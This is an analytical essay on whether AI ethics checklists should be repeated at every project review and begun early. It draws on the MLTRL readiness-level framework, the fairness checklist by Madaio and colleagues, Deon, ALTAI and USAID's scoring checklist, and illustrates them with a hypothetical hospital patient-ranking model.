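# Repeating AI ethics checklists at each project review, and the case for starting early

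## What an AI ethics checklist is and where the advice to repeat it comes from

An AI ethics checklist is a fixed list of questions or tasks about possible harms, which a project team must work through while developing an AI system. A typical question is whether the team has compared the system's error rates for different groups of users. Companies, governments and research institutes have published many such lists since about 2018 as part of their work on AI ethics and safety, which they call responsible AI. A team can go through its list once, shortly before release, or at every development review, beginning when it is still deciding what the system should do.

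In *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) recommend that reviewers go through the organisation's own ethics checklist at every project review. Their process for managing machine learning projects borrows from spacecraft engineering, where a technology moves up through numbered levels of maturity and is reviewed at the end of each. They want the checklist repeated because the review panel and the stakeholders (the people with an interest in the system) change considerably over a project's life. They add that ethics review has to begin early in development so that it can shape the model's specification and keep the finished system from causing unintended bias or harm. Lavin and colleagues (2022) kept the passage word for word in the peer-reviewed version, published under the same title in *Nature Communications*.

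The passage combines three claims that need different evidence. One is that going through the list at several reviews does more good than going through it once. Lavin and colleagues argue for this because the review panel changes. An engineer who joins late never heard the earlier discussions, and a product manager may know things about the users that the researchers did not. That reason does not apply when the same five people review a project from start to finish. Elsewhere in the paper, they also call for a fresh look at ethics as a project nears real use, because the team can then see more clearly what the system will do and to whom. This reason applies even if the panel stays the same.

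The case for starting early is that ethics questions do more good while the team's plans are still open. It is less clear how early to start, because a team that asks about harm on the first day can change anything but has little information to answer with. Lavin and colleagues require notes on ethics at all stages, but they place the ethics conversation they think every organisation should have at the proof of concept, the fifth of their ten levels, because by then the team knows its data and what the model can do.

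The case for repeating a checklist and the case for starting early both depend on the claim that answering its questions leads a team to build a different and less harmful system. If working through the list never changes a decision, starting sooner or repeating it at every review won't help. Lavin and colleagues promise little on this point. They compare their whole framework to "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot" and warn that it does not solve the problem of biased data.

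They also offer little evidence that the ethical part of the framework works. The closest they come is an account of a project to detect meteors in video of the night sky. They think the team would probably have missed a problem with imbalanced data without reviewers from other roles in the room. This favours a mixed panel, but it is the opinion of people who designed the process. The problem was also technical, they don't mention an ethics checklist, and they don't compare the project with a similar one that had no such reviews.

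### The basic terms in one example

Suppose a hospital group wants a model that ranks patients for a programme of extra care. The programme has fewer places than there are patients with complex needs, so a patient's rank largely determines whether they get in.

Before anyone trains the model, the team writes a specification that states what the system should do, for which patients, with what data, and how the team will measure success. Lavin and colleagues build theirs from requirements, each stating one need the product should meet without prescribing a solution. They pair every requirement with verification that the team is building the product correctly and validation that it is building the right product. Most ethical questions at the start of a project are questions of validation.

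The specification has to name the quantity that the model will predict. The hospitals want to find the patients who most need help. Their database doesn't record need, but it does record bills, so the team chooses next year's medical spending. Spending is then a proxy label, a measurable quantity that a model learns to predict in place of what its makers care about.

The project now comes to a gated review, a meeting at the end of a development stage where a panel decides whether the project continues, is sent back or stops. The panel works through a checklist, which might include an item from Deon, the list that the company DrivenData provides in *An ethics checklist for data scientists*, on whether the team has considered the effects of optimising for its chosen metrics. A panel member who takes the item seriously could ask which people become ill without incurring medical bills.

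Suppose nobody does. One group of patients gets less treatment than another group that is just as sick, perhaps because its members live far from a clinic or cannot take time off work, so their bills are lower. The model correctly predicts low spending for them and so ranks them lower than their illness warrants. This is bias, meaning systematic error or disadvantage that falls on one group of people more than another. Testing the model against the bills would not expose it, because the model predicts bills well. The patients who miss out on care suffer a downstream harm, meaning harm that appears after deployment and traces back to an earlier development decision. The panel could have avoided this harm at the first review by sending one line of the specification back for more work. After deployment, the team would have to retrain and retest the model, and the programme would already have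 passed over some of the people it was meant to help.

The example follows a real case, described in the only study that Lavin and colleagues cite in their passage on ethics review. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors reported in *Science* that a commercial tool of this kind, built to predict costs, underestimated the needs of Black patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recounts that health systems already relied on the tool to choose patients. The findings come from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats from the original paper. The study is good evidence that a choice in the specification can lead to bias in use, but it doesn't show that early review prevents this, because Obermeyer and his co-authors did not compare projects with and without an early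 ethics review. They found the fault by examining a system after its deployment, so the study is an example of late review working.

### Impact assessments, audits and ethics boards

A checklist is one of several tools organisations use for similar purposes, and it leaves people to judge how serious a concern is and whether the team's remedy is good enough. *What Are the Ethical Risks of Your AI Project?*, a post on the machine learning blog Unsupervised Thoughts, compared four checklists and found that none of them gives a score for either.

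An impact assessment is a longer written account of whom a system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. For the hospital model, it would name the groups of patients who might lose places and explain how the hospitals plan to protect them. A panel can complete a short checklist in one meeting, while an impact assessment may take weeks of research and consultation. The law requires some impact assessments, such as the data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law.

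An audit checks whether a system, or the process behind it, meets some standard. *The Only Way is Ethics* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) describes audits as tools for finding out whether a process complies with company policy, industry standards or regulations. The builders of the hospital model would fill in the checklist themselves, while an auditor would want to see the completed checklist and proof that the answers were true.

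A research ethics board is a committee that can approve or refuse a study, traditionally one that involves human participants. It usually decides before the study begins, based on a written plan, and does not review each later engineering decision. Ungless and colleagues want organisations that build AI to have at least an ethics review board that evaluates new products and services as well as research plans. Such a board could use a checklist, but its authority comes from its power to refuse.

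These names don't reliably indicate what people do. One of the four "checklists" that Unsupervised Thoughts compares is the Stakeholder Impact Assessment from the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. Another, from the European Union, is titled "assessment list".

### From principles to checklists, 2018 to 2020

Checklists grew out of dissatisfaction with statements of principle, which were numerous by 2019. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 84 sets of principles, which had largely converged on a few ideas such as fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy. Engineers found it hard to turn these ideas into tasks. Two teams could also interpret the same principle in conflicting ways without noticing, as long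 as it stayed abstract.

Data scientists were debating whether their profession needed something like the Hippocratic Oath when Mike Loukides, Hilary Mason and DJ Patil argued for a checklist instead, in O'Reilly's *Of oaths and checklists*. They objected that a person takes an oath once and need never think of it again, whereas a surgeon works through a checklist with every operation. Their model was *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), in which the surgeon Atul Gawande argued that simple lists prevent serious mistakes in hospitals. They offered thirteen short questions of their own and criticised a British government workbook with 46, because they thought so much form-filling would drive out ethical thought.

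Loukides, Mason and Patil told developers to go over the list when starting a product and again at every release. This advice to start early and repeat is more than two years older than the framework of Lavin and colleagues, and its original justification was more modest. Loukides, Mason and Patil wanted developers to see the list at the start so that new requirements would not surprise them at the last minute. They did not mention changing review panels.

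DrivenData drew heavily on that article for Deon, a small program that writes a 21-item checklist into a project's folder. DrivenData recommends running it as the first step of a project. Deon's makers presented it in October 2018 on The Python Podcast.__init__. According to the podcast's summary, keeping ethics in view throughout a project also reduces the total effort of preventing bad outcomes. DrivenData has an unusual rule that anyone who proposes an item for its standard list must supply a published example of actual harm that followed from neglecting the point.

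Madaio and colleagues, three of them at Microsoft, developed their checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. It covers only fairness and follows the stages of development, from the first idea to changes after launch. They disagreed with the earlier lists about the use of yes-or-no questions. Loukides, Mason and Patil liked such questions, for example whether a team has analysed how people could abuse its product, because they leave little room for evasion. Madaio and colleagues thought that they make a decision with many competing considerations look like a simple matter of compliance. They pointed out that pilots and surgeons often use checklists to remember known steps, while structural engineers use them to make sure that the right people have met and talked about risks, many of which nobody can list in advance. They argued that AI ethics is closer to structural engineering.

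The case for repeating a checklist depends on whether it is meant to aid memory or to start a conversation. A memory aid guards against forgetting, so the same person can usefully go through it many times. If the checklist is meant to start a conversation, its value depends on who takes part, so a change of panel is a much stronger reason to repeat it. A list of yes-or-no boxes that are already ticked would do little to start a conversation with a newcomer.

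The European Union developed its list through a more formal process. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for "trustworthy AI" and a draft list of questions, which more than 350 stakeholders helped to test. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) records that the group presented the final version, known as ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. According to the group's website for the list, it shortened the list and worded the questions more plainly in response to feedback from the trial. Use of the list was voluntary, and Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2020) noted that it had no certification scheme and that organisations could add or ignore items.

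DrivenData gives its users the same freedom, and Lavin and colleagues leave the content of the checklist to each organisation. A practical reason for this is that a list general enough for every project can be too vague to help with any particular one, a problem Madaio, Chen and colleagues took up in later research at Microsoft, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*. The drawback is that ethics checklists differ between organisations, so evidence that one works or fails may be of little use in judging another.

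The advice to start early and continue throughout has become common since 2020, though its advocates give different reasons. Unsupervised Thoughts recommends returning to the answers as the project advances or its context changes. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants that updates government guidance from 2019, advises teams to consider social and ethical implications at every stage because the risks of a new technology are not all apparent at once. Ungless and colleagues, writing for people who work with large language models, advise teams to think about ethics from the very beginning because they can then question every aspect of the project, including whether anyone should take on the task at all.

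## How a checklist is built into a sequence of project reviews

A team can repeat a checklist at every review only if it holds reviews at set points. Lavin and colleagues adapt their reviews from NASA's technology readiness levels. *Machine Learning for Cardiovascular Outcomes From Wearable Data* describes NASA's scale as running from 1 for basic research to 9 for launch operations. In *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, Lavin and Renard (2020) considered NASA's process "overkill" for machine learning and proposed a leaner one at a workshop. The 2021 framework, Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels, is a much longer version of that proposal.

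The framework has ten levels, numbered 0 to 9. A level describes the maturity of a model, a data pipeline, a piece of software or some combination of them, and a whole system is only as mature as its least mature part. Each level ends with a gated review, where the team presents its work and the evidence that it meets the requirements. The reviewers can move the technology up a level, give the team tasks to finish first, or send part of the work back to an earlier level. Everyone then discusses how the process went.

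| Level | What the team does | Who joins | What the review decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Works out an idea and its mathematics | The head of the research group, who is the only reviewer | Whether the idea is sound and worth experiments |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Runs small experiments on sample data | Other members of the research team | Whether the experiments are rigorous |
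| 2. Proof of principle | Tests the model in simulated conditions and writes the research requirements | Nobody specified | Whether to build a prototype, continue the research or do both |
| 3. System development | Rewrites the code so that others can rely on it | Colleagues from applied AI and engineering | Whether the software and its documentation are sound |
| 4. Proof of concept | Tries the model on real data for possible uses | Product managers and others from outside research | Whether to develop an application |
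| 5. Capability | Hands the work from research to product development and drafts the product requirements | An interdisciplinary working group | Whether to commit money and staff to a product |
| 6. Application development | Brings the code up to product standard | Designers and more software engineers | Whether the code, the product requirements and legal compliance are good enough |
| 7. Integration | Connects the model to existing systems | Infrastructure engineers and quality assurance staff | Whether the data pipelines and tests are adequate |
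| 8. Mission-ready | Tests the final system under expected conditions | Representatives of all the stakeholders | Whether to deploy, and when |
| 9. Deployment | Monitors the system and plans improvements | The system's owners, who repeat the review at regular intervals | Whether any part should go back to an earlier level |

For Levels 5 to 7, Lavin and colleagues mostly describe the people doing the work and don't say exactly who is on the panel. But the group changes a lot between Level 0, where the research lead reviews alone, and the full meeting at Level 8. This change supports the paper's main reason for repeating the checklist.

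The earliest reviews also have the narrowest panels. At Level 1 everyone on the panel is a researcher, so a question about who might be harmed goes to people who may never have met a user. An organisation can invite others sooner. In a particle physics project that Lavin and colleagues describe in the 2022 version, physicists from the research centre CERN took part in the reviews at Levels 1 and 2. But the standard process doesn't bring in product managers until Level 4, and it never requires patients, customers or other affected people to be on the panel.

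### Where ethics comes in, and what "early" means

Every review must go through the organisation's ethics checklist, according to the paper's methods section. The team also keeps a summary document called the TRL Card, which it starts at the end of Level 0 and updates at every level. The card lists the project's owners, reviewers and version numbers, along with things that developers tend to know but forget to pass on, such as the assumptions behind a model or the biases in a dataset. The team must also add notes on ethics to the card at each stage, usually with a link to the longer checklist.

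The descriptions of the individual levels require less. They put the ethics conversation at Level 4, the proof of concept, and a second look at Level 6. In the 2022 version, reviewers should also emphasise ethics at Level 7, because by then the team has many tests in place and still has some time before release. The other seven levels have no ethics instructions of their own. Lavin and colleagues may mean a quick pass through the list at every review and a proper discussion at three of them, which would reconcile the two parts of the paper, but they don't say so.

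The rule that the ethics checklist be repeated at every review was a late addition. In 2020 Lavin and Renard wrote only that an organisation would "ideally" have an ethics review process and that Level 4 was the right place for it, without asking for it to be repeated.

The materials that the team later released don't fully follow the rule either. Their online repository, *Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels*, contains an ethics checklist from a machine learning company with 200 staff. The company's ethics council drafted it, all the teams commented, and the executives and board approved it. The checklist has one form for before development and one for after, but none for the reviews in between. The repository also has two sample cards for an optimisation algorithm. On the Level 4 card, the ethics check is still marked "WIP" (work in progress), although the team has already written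 its debrief for that level. On the Level 8 card, for a system that uses the algorithm to position solar panels, the check is complete. An organisation that copied these examples would review ethics only at the beginning and end, and might let a project through Level 4 with its ethics check unfinished.

Lavin and colleagues refer the reader back to the level descriptions when they argue for early ethics review, so by "early" they presumably mean Level 4. The team writes its research requirements at Level 2 and drafts its product requirements at Level 5. An ethics conversation at Level 4 can therefore shape the product requirements, but the team would have to reopen the research requirements to change them.

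Either document can matter more, depending on the project. In the hospital example, the harmful decision was to predict medical spending instead of medical need. If researchers wrote that decision into their requirements at Level 2, they would build and test a spending model for two more levels before the main ethics discussion. The checklist at the Level 2 review could catch the mistake sooner, but only if someone on the panel of researchers asked the right question.

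Many teams would never face that delay, because few companies do basic research. Lavin and colleagues expect a team that uses an existing model to start at Level 3 or 4, and their own project on sorting recyclable waste began at Level 4. Such a team has the ethics conversation at its first or second review. A hospital that trained a standard model on its own records would probably be in this position, choosing what to predict at about the time the panel was discussing ethics.

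Other frameworks place the difficult questions earlier. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) surveys the readiness scales proposed for AI. One of them, an eleven-level scale by Müller and co-authors, requires a team to define the problem, audit its data and check legal compliance before it begins technical work. This is a much stricter idea of "early", but it gives the team less information to answer with than it would have at Level 4.

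### Sending work back

Suppose the hospital's panel notices the problem with medical bills at Level 6. If projects can only move forwards, the panel can approve the model or hold the project at Level 6 while the team tidies the code and writes a warning for users. Neither option changes what the model predicts. The panel could also cancel the project, but it probably won't, because that is a drastic response to one bad line in the specification and managers who have paid for the work so far will resist it.

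Lavin and colleagues also let a panel move a component down to an earlier level, which they call a switchback. The component must then meet the requirements and pass the reviews of each level again. They distinguish this from the usual practice of retraining a model on more data and carrying on. A system is only as mature as its least mature part, so sending the choice of label back to Level 2 would put the whole hospital system at Level 2. The new version would also go through the ethics checklist again as it moved back up the levels.

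An ethics objection would normally take the form of a review switchback, in which the panel at a gated review sends a project back, commonly from Level 6 or 7 to Level 4. Lavin and colleagues say that business needs and timing often drive these decisions, for instance when funding shifts. They don't mention ethics as a reason, and none of the switchbacks in their project accounts follows from an ethical objection.

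Technical surprises lead to what Lavin and colleagues call discovery switchbacks, in which a project returns to an earlier level. Their 2022 version gives the example of a vision algorithm that works only with a class of camera that may not be available in production. The team takes it from Level 6 back to Level 3 and validates it again on a cheaper camera. A team could discover an unfair error rate in the same way if someone had planned a test that compared groups of users.

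Embedded switchbacks are built into the process, so nobody has to argue for them. One goes from Level 4 to Level 2 and another from Level 9 to Level 4. Any change to a component of a deployed system must also go back to Level 7 or earlier. This matters for ethics because an update can make a harmless system harmful. But a change that goes back only to Level 7 skips the ethics conversation at Level 4 and the compulsory legal check at Level 6. If the hospital added a new source of patient data, a panel would have good reason to insist on going back further than Level 7.

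Lavin and colleagues note that a project that began at Level 4 may lack the people and skills for research, and they advise against sending it back to Level 2. Many projects begin at about Level 4, so a panel can send them back fewer levels than the diagram suggests. To question the basic aim of such a project, it would have to ask for a kind of work that the team had never done.

### Scoring the risks

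Lavin and colleagues want the team to attach a risk score to each technical and product requirement. The formula is:

risk = p(failure) × value

Here p(failure) is the probability that the system will fail to meet the requirement, and the value is a whole number from 1 to 10 that rates the component's importance. The paper does not explain how a team should estimate either number.

One requirement for the hospital model is that the ranking must load within two seconds. The team thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of missing this target and gives the requirement a value of 2, so the risk is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Another requirement is that equally ill patients must receive equal ranks, whichever group they belong to. The team gives this the maximum value of 10 but sees no reason to expect trouble and puts the chance of failure at 5 per cent. The risk is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, slightly lower than the risk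 for loading time.

The order matters because Lavin and colleagues use the risk table to choose the critical scenarios that need tests at Level 7. Suppose a panel member asks about patients who are ill but have small bills. The team looks into it and raises the estimated chance of failure to 60 per cent. The score rises to 6.0, and unfair ranking moves to the top of the table. A good question at a review can therefore change the score far more than refining the arithmetic can.

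The formula was meant for engineering faults and suits them better than ethical harms. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails from records of similar sensors, but a team rarely has such records for discrimination by a system that nobody has used yet. The people most likely to underestimate the probability are those who haven't noticed the problem. The scale's maximum is also too low. A requirement whose failure could kill people gets a value of 10, only five times the value of the one about loading speed. The formula also doesn't account for who bears the harm, so a serious injustice to a small group can look like a modest average loss.

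Multiplication also allows a low probability to cancel out a very high value. This is reasonable for deciding which tests to run first, but less so for harms that an organisation should not trade against convenience. Some other scales in the survey by Vasquez and colleagues avoid the problem by setting minimum standards. In a framework by Browne and co-authors, a system cannot advance until it reaches a threshold in each of five areas, including governance and the readiness of its human users. Some products already on the market, which would be Level 9 on NASA's scale, were rated as low as Level 1 under this framework. A team could combine the two methods by using the formula to order its tests and making fairness between patient groups a condition for passing the review.

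Lavin and colleagues recommend the scores for security and privacy at Level 4, but do not apply them to discrimination. Scoring discrimination too, even with rough numbers, would put fairness in the requirements document next to speed and accuracy, where the engineers have to deal with it.

### A project in neuropathology

The fullest example of the process concerns software that helps specialists look for cancer in brain tissue. It began at Levels 0 and 1 as pure mathematics, with no medical purpose. Lavin and a colleague, Louise Naud, were studying curved geometric spaces and discovered that a model using one could sort images into a hierarchy without labels from people. At Level 2 the team tested the method on artificial data, found it could identify unusual images, and decided to develop it further.

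Between Levels 3 and 5, the team chose two uses, finding defects in metal surfaces and examining slides of brain tissue. According to the 2022 account, the reviews at this stage led the team to require that the system express its uncertainty, that users be able to interpret its results, and that a human expert stay involved. In the 2021 account, the team made the expert's involvement a technical requirement at Level 4. Both accounts also describe a worry about feedback loops, in which doctors gradually feed the system the slides they find hardest and so distort the data it learns from. Bringing in medical experts early helped the team plan checks for this.

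This is the closest the paper comes to describing an early review that makes a system safer by changing its specification. Keeping a doctor in charge of the diagnosis is an ethical matter as well as a technical one, but Lavin and colleagues credit the general reviews, the data management checks and the advice of medical experts. They don't report that the ethics checklist raised any of these points.

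The ethics entry in the project's TRL Card at Level 4 refers readers to other documents for the demographics of the patients. It notes that the data are anonymous, that the software runs without the accompanying personal details, and that the team has completed the company's ethics checklist. A new reviewer can't tell from the entry which questions caused difficulty, who answered them or what the team changed. The card's claimed accuracy is above 97 per cent for the five main types of brain cancer, but the published extract doesn't break this down by patient group. Removing personal details protects privacy, but it may also make it harder to compare accuracy between groups.

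The card is at least partly an illustration, since the product's owner and reviewer are listed as S. Wozniak and S. Jobs, after the founders of Apple. The same names appear on the card for a solar panel project that Lavin and Renard published in 2020, where the ethics entry is a flat statement that the datasets contain no biases and that the team has completed the checklist. If real cards are this brief, a panel whose members change would learn little from them. A newcomer would have to open the full checklist, and nothing on the card would prompt them to do so.

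At Level 6 the project split, with some people building the product while others continued the research with doctors. A pharmaceutical company then took over the medical version to fit it into its own software. Lavin and colleagues say that the project's documents made the transfer easier, but they give no results from using the medical version on patients. The version for metal surfaces stayed with the team and reached deployment, where the switchback from Level 9 to Level 4 helped the team use feedback from the field. The balance between false alarms and missed defects shifted when conditions differed between sites, and the team added a check for this shift to its automatic tests.

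### How good the evidence is

The five sets of examples in the 2022 paper come from people who helped to design or apply the framework, and they say more than once what would have gone wrong without it. In the physics project, for example, they think an obstacle to connecting old and new software might have become insurmountable if the process had not forced the team to consider it at Level 3. They may be right, but here too they have no comparison project. Lavin and colleagues state in the journal version that they generated and analysed no datasets for the study. They suggest that organisations could measure how long projects spend at each level and how often they return to an earlier one, but publish no such figures themselves.

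Lavin and colleagues offer even less evidence on ethics. Apart from the neuropathology project, the most relevant example is the meteor-detection project. At Level 1, the documentation prompted that team to think about privacy and data sharing, because the cameras came from many different sources and the results would be public. This supports asking some ethical questions long before Level 4, though Lavin and colleagues don't say whether the team did anything differently as a result.

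This part of the framework changed little in peer review. The journal version gives more detail on data and on each level's review, includes the camera example, and renames Level 8 from "flight-ready" to "mission-ready". It also acknowledges that the whole process may be too much for simple uses, for which a subset may be enough. But it adds no evidence for repeating the checklist.

Other organisations have since adopted readiness levels more than the reviews. Mayo Clinic Laboratories published a teaching exercise in which doctors decide the maturity of a hospital's model for predicting which patients might have a bad experience at the laboratory. The correct answer is Level 4. The exercise recommends recording ethical matters on TRL Cards, but doctors work out the level from facts about the data, the software and the intended users. They are not told whether the team has held the ethics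 conversation that belongs to that level.

*Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* also uses the levels, in a version adapted to machine learning, to grade published studies by how close the technology was to routine clinical use. Two reviewers did the grading and chose the lower level when a report left them in doubt. They were judging finished papers, so they had no project to send back. The Norwegian energy company Equinor comes closer to a review process. Its *AI Governance* sets minimum governance requirements for developers to meet at each readiness level, though the company may have started from NASA's scale and not from Lavin and colleagues. None of these examples tests whether repeating an ethics checklist improves a system.

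Outsiders would find such a test difficult to carry out because the framework depends on internal documents they rarely see, as Vasquez and colleagues point out. They therefore built a tool in which several language models estimate a project's level from a written description. The tool lowers the estimate if the description reveals a problem, such as doubts about whether the team may legally use its data. Omissions, such as not mentioning an ethics review, don't change the estimate.

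## What the checklists ask at each stage

The questions a panel discusses depend on the checklist its organisation has chosen or written. The fairness checklist by Madaio and colleagues is worth examining closely because it has separate items for each project stage, and its makers published an account of how they wrote it.

The researchers began with 14 interviews, asking people who build AI systems how they dealt with unfairness and what they would want from a checklist. They showed the interviewees a surgical checklist as an example, but no AI checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and others at their institution drafted a first version from existing checklists and research. The researchers then held two rounds of workshops on the draft. Participants put sticky notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items their teams would find easy or hard. In the second round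 they also commented on storyboards of teams using the checklist well or badly.

The 48 participants worked on 37 products, services and consulting projects. Fifteen were product or programme managers and 13 were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The rest were designers, software engineers, researchers, consultants and content editors. Few earlier lists had involved practitioners in this way. But Madaio and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, so people who already cared about fairness were probably more likely to volunteer. They also recruited only people who make AI systems, and nobody represented the people those systems affect. The 19 workshops in the second round had 21 participants in total, so nearly all were conversations with one person. They are good evidence of what individuals thought of the items, but don't show how a team would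 argue over them in a meeting.

### The six stages

The finished list, Madaio and colleagues' *AI Fairness Checklist*, attaches the items for each stage to meetings that many teams already hold.

| Stage | Meetings | Examples of items |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Early planning meetings, pre-mortems, meetings to approve a product idea | Consider whether the system should exist and whether it should use AI. Consider who will gain and lose power. Find out whether any group would prefer that nobody built it. |
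| Define | Specification reviews, game plan reviews, design reviews | Examine the assumptions behind the model's objective and performance measures. Consider collecting extra data on smaller groups. Set fairness criteria and decide how far the system may depart from them. |
| Prototype | Go/no-go discussions, code reviews | Test the prototype against the fairness criteria. Look for differences between the development environment and real use. Break down the results of user tests by group. |
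| Build | Go/no-go discussions, code reviews, ship reviews | Repeat the fairness and user tests on the production system. Update the documentation. Ask affected groups, experts and colleagues for their concerns. |
| Launch | Ship review before launch, code reviews | Set up a process for responding to complaints. Decide when to withdraw or shut down the system. Take part in public benchmarks. |
| Evolve | Regular product reviews, code reviews | Watch for affected groups that nobody expected. Check whether the system still meets the fairness criteria. Revise it as social norms change. |

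In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. In a ship review, it decides whether a product is ready for release. Madaio and colleagues call these meetings "pause points", a term from medicine, and asked participants when their teams already paused to review their work. Research in aviation and medicine had found that people use checklists more when the items come at a suitable moment. A team with a regular design review can add fairness to the agenda without arranging another meeting, but participants from startups said they had no formal process for any part of software development. Some of the suggested meetings are also poorly suited to the items. Code reviews appear at four of the six stages, but a programmer checking a colleague's changes can do little about how the company handles complaints.

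In the hospital example, the define stage would matter most. The team would have to state the model's objective and the assumptions it made in turning the system's purpose into a design. One assumption would be that patients who need more care have higher bills. Once somebody had written that down, a colleague could dispute it. In Lavin and colleagues' process, this item could come up at Level 2, well before the main ethics conversation.

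After most groups of items, Madaio and colleagues tell the team to revise the work if it has found a possible harm. If the team can't remove the harm, it should record why, make a contingency plan and consider abandoning the project. Once the system is in use, the team should consider withdrawing it or shutting it down.

### What the practitioners wanted and feared

Many participants said their existing fairness efforts were improvised. One said that an engineer would occasionally notice something that looked unfair, and the team would discuss it and find a fix. Another, who had no official checkpoint at which to raise concerns, felt reduced to being an "annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried that speaking up would hurt their careers.

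Participants hoped a checklist would make such objections a normal part of the job. One recalled that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, but would now delay a release over them. Participants also wanted templates, freedom to adapt the items to their own product, and support from senior managers. Some wanted to tie fairness to the measures their company used to judge teams. A manager suggested a quarterly report to a vice-president that rated each product manager's performance on fairness green, yellow or red.

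The participants' main fear was that colleagues might complete the items superficially and conclude that the system was fair, as one had seen happen with security checklists. Some also expected teams to game any numerical target. Teams could game the quarterly colour ratings too, so what the participants wanted conflicted with what they feared. Madaio and colleagues gave priority to the fears, so their checklist has no pass marks and has each team define its own fairness criteria. However, a team in a hurry can choose criteria it is sure to meet, and the checklist relies on the people in the meeting to object.

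Participants expected consulting affected people and monitoring fairness after release to be especially difficult. Once a system was in use, product teams typically tracked measures like speed and revenue but did not track fairness, even when they had tested for it before release. Madaio and colleagues still kept both kinds of item in the checklist, but acknowledged that good methods for them were lacking.

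They suggest that the main benefit of an ethics checklist may be to prompt discussion that would not otherwise happen. This is plausible, and they cite surgery, where nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced checklists. But they had not watched any team use the finished AI checklist, and they left pilot studies for later. If they are right, a completed form is weak evidence that the checklist worked, and an organisation would also need to know what people discussed and what they changed.

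### Yes-or-no questions and self-ratings

DrivenData groups Deon's 21 yes-or-no questions under data collection, data storage, analysis, modelling and deployment. One is whether the team has tested the model's results for fairness across affected groups, and another is whether it can turn the model off if necessary. Factual questions like these are hard to evade. But four of the 21 begin with "Have we considered", and a team can truthfully answer yes after a minute's thought. DrivenData wants teams to discuss the questions and document those discussions, but it sees the main benefit as making sure that busy people don't overlook important work. Deon is therefore closer to a memory aid than the fairness checklist is.

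Deon also starts later, with a section on collecting data, so it has no question about whether to build the system at all. The item on the effects of the chosen metrics, which might have helped the hospital team, is in the modelling section. Unless a team read the whole list on the first day, it might have written medical spending into the specification before reaching that item.

This lack of early questions extends beyond checklists. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) examined 24 schemes from an OECD catalogue that award AI systems a mark of trustworthiness or quality. The schemes most often covered testing and operation, and much less often planning, design or data collection. This is only a rough picture, because the researchers relied on the catalogue's labels without checking them.

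ALTAI is organized by principle, with a section for each of its seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends a team that includes developers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will use the system. The team answers the questions and rates its own compliance with each requirement. An online tool then displays the ratings and offers recommendations based on particular answers. The group does not guarantee that a system with good ratings meets the requirements.

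Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, tried ALTAI on a prototype that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian, treating the prototype as the product of a fictional parts supplier. They found most of the questions useful but set aside the whole section on society and the environment as too broad for a supplier. They also skipped the questions on accessibility, because the car manufacturer would design the controls and displays. A supplier can reasonably pass such questions on, but then someone at the manufacturer has to answer them.

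Borg and colleagues also found that much of the accountability section repeated earlier questions, and that ALTAI often read like a checklist for a finished product. They recommended separate versions for the concept, development and operation of a system. ALTAI's arrangement makes all the privacy questions easy to find, but a panel reviewing a specification has to work out which of them it can already answer.

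Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, object that checklists such as ALTAI consist mostly of simple yes-or-no checks and don't measure qualities such as fairness. They propose an assurance case, a structured argument in which the makers support each claim about a system with evidence that experts or regulators can check. A team would find it much harder to answer "yes" without evidence, but an assurance case would also take far more work than a checklist, so the team might struggle to produce a new one for every review.

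### How a total score can hide a serious failing

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) wrote the *Checklist for AI Deployment* for policymakers and technical teams preparing to use AI in government. It has 30 questions in six sections, and each "yes" earns one point. The checklist is meant for the beginning of the design phase and takes about 15 minutes to complete. If any section scores less than five out of five, USAID suggests reconsidering the project's feasibility or design.

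Suppose two public hospitals score their plans for a model that ranks patients for extra care.

| Section | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory framework | 5 | 5 |
| Decisions | 5 | 5 |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | 4 | 5 |
| Consultations | 5 | 4 |
| Procurement | 5 | 3 |
| End of life | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 26 |

Hospital A scores higher than Hospital B, although its project is more dangerous. It loses only one point, on procedural fairness. It has no tool for assessing bias and no system for auditing the model, and the model would pass over sick patients whose bills are low. Hospital B loses four points because it collects feedback only by email, has not approached local suppliers, gives its procurement staff too little support and holds no public dialogue with the developers about the system's future.

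This happens because every question has the same weight, however much harm a "no" might signal. The regulatory section adds to the problem because most of its five points depend on the country's policies and institutions. A badly designed project can get those points without its team doing anything.

USAID's section scores help, since Hospital A's four out of five for risk assessment would be a reason to look again. But some questions have several parts, and a team gets the full point for answering "yes" to at least half of them. The question on data quality has four parts, so a hospital that has made someone accountable for the system and published its datasets gets the point even without a documented process for testing the data for bias. The question on procedural fairness has three. If Hospital A set up an audit system and already had a process for approving projects, it would get this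 point too, still without a tool for assessing bias. Its total would rise to 30 out of 30, and the section scores would no longer show a problem.

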